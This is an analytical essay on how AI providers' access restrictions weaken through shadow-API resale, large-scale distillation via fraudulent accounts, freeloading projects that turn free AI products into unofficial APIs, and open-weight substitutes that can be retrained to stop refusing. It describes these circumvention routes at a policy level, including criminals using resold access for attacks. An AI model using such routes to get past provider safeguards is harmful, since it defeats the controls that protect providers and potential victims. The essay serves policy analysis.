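Anthropic also excludes China and Russia, and since September 2025 it has considered a company's ownership as well as its location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from restricted regions had kept using its services through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule excludes companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based there. If a Shenzhen company owned 60% of a design studio in Singapore, the studio could not use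 Claude.

Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried that these companies could use Claude for distillation and to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. But the rule covers Chinese-owned companies that don't compete with Anthropic, such as the maker of a recipe app, as well as AI labs, so it also loses Anthropic customers. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions. If Anthropic had only wanted to hold back competitors, it could have written a rule that lost it less revenue. TRT World also called the rule the first public block by a major US AI company based on ownership.

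In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies, wherever they worked. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that Anthropic's new list of supported countries, in force since 12 November, was identical to the previous list from May. Anthropic had already excluded those employees. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes to its wider policy as clarifications.

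The current rules exclude people in an unsupported region, companies incorporated or headquartered there, and companies controlled or majority-owned from there. Citizenship is not a criterion, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin and works for a German company should be able to use Claude.

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, and it may ask for a government document and a selfie. The results have been uneven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a subscriber whose Chinese passport passed a review but who later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, then lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after checks that involved Chinese passports. Anthropic had published no total for checks or closures by then, so outsiders can't tell whether these closures were rare mistakes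 or whether reviewers often treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives.

### What resellers deliver

Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models, including in regions the models' providers exclude, without disclosing how they get it. The definition excludes OpenRouter and other routers that disclose where they send requests. Under OpenAI's November 2026 policy, even resellers that disclose their routing need OpenAI's approval.

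The researchers first examined papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 of which relied on at least one shadow API. They then searched other published code for the same services, and in total identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the authors worked at institutions in regions such as China. Much of the demand for shadow APIs therefore came from scientists with ordinary reasons for wanting a good model.

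To find out what customers were getting, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, chosen partly for their popularity. Each claimed to offer the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 combinations of service and model. The researchers sent the same questions to the services and to the official APIs, and averaged the results over three runs. They also used fingerprinting, a technique that compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models.

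The services often performed much worse than the official APIs, with gaps of up to 47.21%. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three services. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the fingerprint test and another three differed substantially from the official model.

Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a failed test suggests but does not prove that the service supplied a different model. It also doesn't show whether the operator meant to deceive anyone. The results cover only three services. But a gap of more than 40 points on a medical exam is too large to dismiss as noise, and a scientist who relied on the resold version could have published badly wrong conclusions about Gemini.

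These findings suggest that providers' restrictions partly survive resale, because someone who pays a reseller for a restricted model may get a weaker one. Sellers are also unreliable in other ways. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. But 10 of the 24 combinations showed neither kind of fingerprint problem, so some customers probably did get the model they paid for. Safety behaviour was also unpredictable, with some resold models scoring nearly twice as high as the official version on one measure of harmful output and others scoring lower.

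Some programmers give away the kind of access that resellers charge for. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free versions of AI products into unofficial APIs. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93.0% of the projects began in 2026. That share may overstate the growth, because older projects may have disappeared before the researchers looked. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could find, 58 explicitly forbade at least one of the practices involved.

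The ten most popular projects had 89.0% of all the stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, and one had 75,841. Hosting sites could therefore affect many users by removing a few projects, although others could republish the code. The projects probably harm providers' budgets more than safety, because free products normally offer models that anyone can already use and that have safeguards trained into them.

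Resold access has also reached criminals. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access. If a provider shut down every reseller, these attackers could still use the open models.

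Resale undermines a restriction sooner when more people have legitimate access. Millions of people can open an ordinary Claude account, so many of them could resell access to users in a banned region. Trusted access is harder to resell because the provider has checked each customer and can link misuse to a small number of accounts. The provider can also limit a model to approved network addresses, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber.

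### Copying by the million

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. It said that such labs buy access from resellers, and that one reseller's network had controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

In total, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later disclosures described larger campaigns:

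| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Date of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba, later count | 151 million | September 2026 |

The June figure comes from a letter to two US senators, reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

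The September figure is less certain because it comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's report. It is more than five times the June count, perhaps because Anthropic found more traffic or covered a longer period. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven labs, including Zhipu and Xiaomi.

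Each account sent only a modest amount of traffic. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter average about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer using a coding agent can easily send more than that in an hour, so a per-account cap low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

Copying on this scale may also be cheap. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 28.8 million answers would contain 28.8 billion tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's current output price of $20 per million tokens, they would cost about $576,000, plus the cost of the questions. Developing a leading model costs far more, so a higher price would probably not deter a large lab, but it would hurt small builders.

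Anthropic noticed MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A new model's head start can therefore begin to shrink within a day of release if a lab is already copying the provider's models.

Anthropic warned in an August risk report, according to 龙, that a copied model without enough safeguards could cause harm even if the original had strict protections. Advocates of open-source software reply that open models, including some distilled from Anthropic's, help developers defend themselves against cyberattacks. The same model can do both, since attackers and defenders can each use a program that finds software flaws. Anthropic's argument is stronger for skills with few defensive uses, such as designing a biological weapon.

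### How much copying explains

Nobody outside the accused labs knows how much these campaigns improved their models. Anthropic claims that the labs' apparently rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale. The National Security Agency published an advisory in September, and US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). But EconoTimes points out that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

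Anthropic can count exchanges and trace accounts, so it has good evidence that copying took place. It would need different evidence to show that the copying improved a competitor's model, because it doesn't know what else the model was trained on.

Copying can help, as it did with mathematics in the small-model experiment that Panfilov and colleagues cite. But that experiment doesn't show how much a large lab with its own researchers would gain.

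The exchange counts don't settle the matter either. Anthropic attributed nearly 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, but a few carefully chosen answers may be worth more than millions of routine ones, and Anthropic may have missed some of the traffic.

Anthropic has an interest in how much of Chinese labs' progress is attributed to copying, because it supports export controls, the US government's limits on selling advanced chips to China. If the labs advance mainly through their own research, critics can argue that the controls have failed. Anthropic argues that the labs need advanced chips to copy models on a large scale, so the controls limit copying as well. Its interest doesn't make its claims false, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the labs' progress comes from copying.

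Anthropic could make its claim easier to check by publishing how much MiniMax's new model improved at coding and tool use compared with other skills. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and knew that the campaign focused on those two skills. A much larger gain in them would suggest that copying had worked, although MiniMax may also have put more of its own effort into them.

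If copying accounts for much of the labs' progress, a provider that stopped it could keep its lead for longer. But if the labs would have progressed almost as fast without copying, stricter account checks would burden honest customers and barely delay competing models.

### How close the substitutes are

Someone who wants to misuse a restricted model but can't buy or copy it can wait for a comparable one. Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them once they are released, and users can retrain them to stop refusing requests.

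The wait for a comparable open-weight model is short. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

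In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of illicit copying, which may have helped Moonshot close the gap. Amazon was not among the accused, and its model was still only about six months behind. The comparison is crude because the two companies have different staff, data and aims, but it suggests that the lead would remain fairly short even without illicit copying.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A general lag of three months can therefore understate how long a particular restriction will last. It can also overstate the duration, because a model with average overall scores may be very good at one dangerous task.

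If the cybersecurity lag holds, open-weight models should match OpenAI's November release, GPT-6 Cyber, in about May or June 2027. It could take longer, because GPT-6 Cyber is better at hacking than the public models that others might learn from. The restriction could also end sooner in practice if a competitor sells a similar capability with weaker checks, even in a closed model.

### The earliest of three dates

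The three routes suggest a simple estimate of how long a restriction holds. Let *L* be the length of the restriction in months, and let *r*, *c* and *s* be the months until determined misusers can get the capability through resale, copying or a substitute:

```
months of real restraint       = the smallest of L, r, c and s
months that bind only the rest = L - months of real restraint
```

A restriction holds only until resale, copying or a substitute first gives people a way around it. If a substitute will arrive in six months, preventing resale for two years adds nothing after the sixth month. A provider should therefore work on whichever route is likely to open first, and stop adding burdens to the others once they would stay closed for longer than that one.

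| Length of the restriction | First route opens after | Restrains determined misusers for | Binds only those who obey for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0 months |

If a substitute appears six months into a twelve-month restriction, then for the remaining six months the restriction binds only those who obey it. An attacker can run the capability on a rented computer, while a security start-up that follows the rule still can't offer it. The start-up also can't compete with the provider's own security product if that product has the capability. By then the restriction has lost most of its safety benefit but still limits competition.

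A provider could reduce this problem by reviewing a restriction as soon as a comparable model appears elsewhere. It would have to publish the tests it uses to decide whether a model is comparable, since otherwise it could always claim that its own model was still uniquely dangerous.

A short restriction can have a lasting effect if the provider repeats it with each new model. Suppose defenders always get a new model six months before everyone else. By the time one restriction ends, defenders have the next model, so attackers are always using tools that are at least six months old. This works only as long as the provider keeps its lead.

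The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats a capability as something people either have or lack, but a reseller may supply the wrong model, and a copy may be worse than the original. The estimate also covers only determined misusers, who may be a small minority, though perhaps a very harmful one.

### What a delay can still achieve

The best reason to accept a temporary restriction is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws. The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. If software makers fixed 15% of the remaining flaws each month, they would fix 39% of the original flaws in three months and 62% in six.

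Giving approved users early access can lead to fixes. OpenAI's restricted models helped them find flaws in Firefox and Chrome, which the browsers' makers then began to fix. But according to EconoTimes, a list of software flaws published by Anthropic marked 5,087 as disclosed and 217 as fixed on 2 November 2026, or about one fix for every 23 disclosures. Some of those disclosures may have been recent, and one fix in a popular program can protect millions of people. Even so, if this pace is typical, most of the flaws will still be unfixed when a comparable open-weight model arrives.

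Users also have to install the fixes. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the autumn's attacks were of familiar kinds, though faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many victims probably had weaknesses that defenders already knew how to deal with. Prompt updates would have helped them more than a longer restriction.

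Delaying misuse helps less with pathogens than with software vulnerabilities. Software makers can use the time to patch a browser, but there is no equivalent fix for how the human body responds to a pathogen. Health authorities can stockpile vaccines or improve monitoring, which takes much longer than a software update. A six-month delay is therefore a weaker justification for a restriction against biological weapons, and the case for one depends more on how many people the restriction deters altogether.

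People who would misuse a model on impulse may give up if they have to find a reseller or set up an open model. A restriction can therefore still reduce harm after it has stopped restraining determined attackers. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a freely available capability, and 900 of them give up when it takes more effort. If each of those 900 would have done one unit of harm and each of the other 100 does 20 units, the restriction prevents 900 of 2,900 units, or about 31%.

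Zhang and colleagues found that unofficial access is often unreliable, which gives this argument some support. Hou and colleagues' results count against it, because a popular ready-made project saves its users most of the effort. Neither group measured how many people gave up, and the rise in attacks reported by the National Cyber Security Centre suggests that the effort is now small for many criminals. A provider could learn more by surveying people it has turned away or tracking whether banned users return, though those who give up quietly are hard to count.

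Providers also argue that keeping a model behind an interface gives them records that help catch offenders. Anthropic's disclosures are the strongest evidence. Anthropic attributed its February cases to particular labs with high confidence and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

Identifying offenders has not stopped them, however. The Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic publicly described the first three campaigns and said it had strengthened its checks, and it involved more exchanges than those three combined. The US government has also been cautious about penalties. AsiaOne reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off placing DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though a government committee considered the company a national security risk. Records are more useful against an offender the police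 can reach, such as an employee who misuses a bank's approved account.

They also exist only while misusers stay on the provider's service. If a provider blocks a suspicious user who can switch to an equally good open-weight model, it loses the chance to watch that user and warn possible victims. Blocking is usually safer when no such substitute exists, but when one does, it may sometimes be better to let the account continue with limited capabilities while investigators identify the user.
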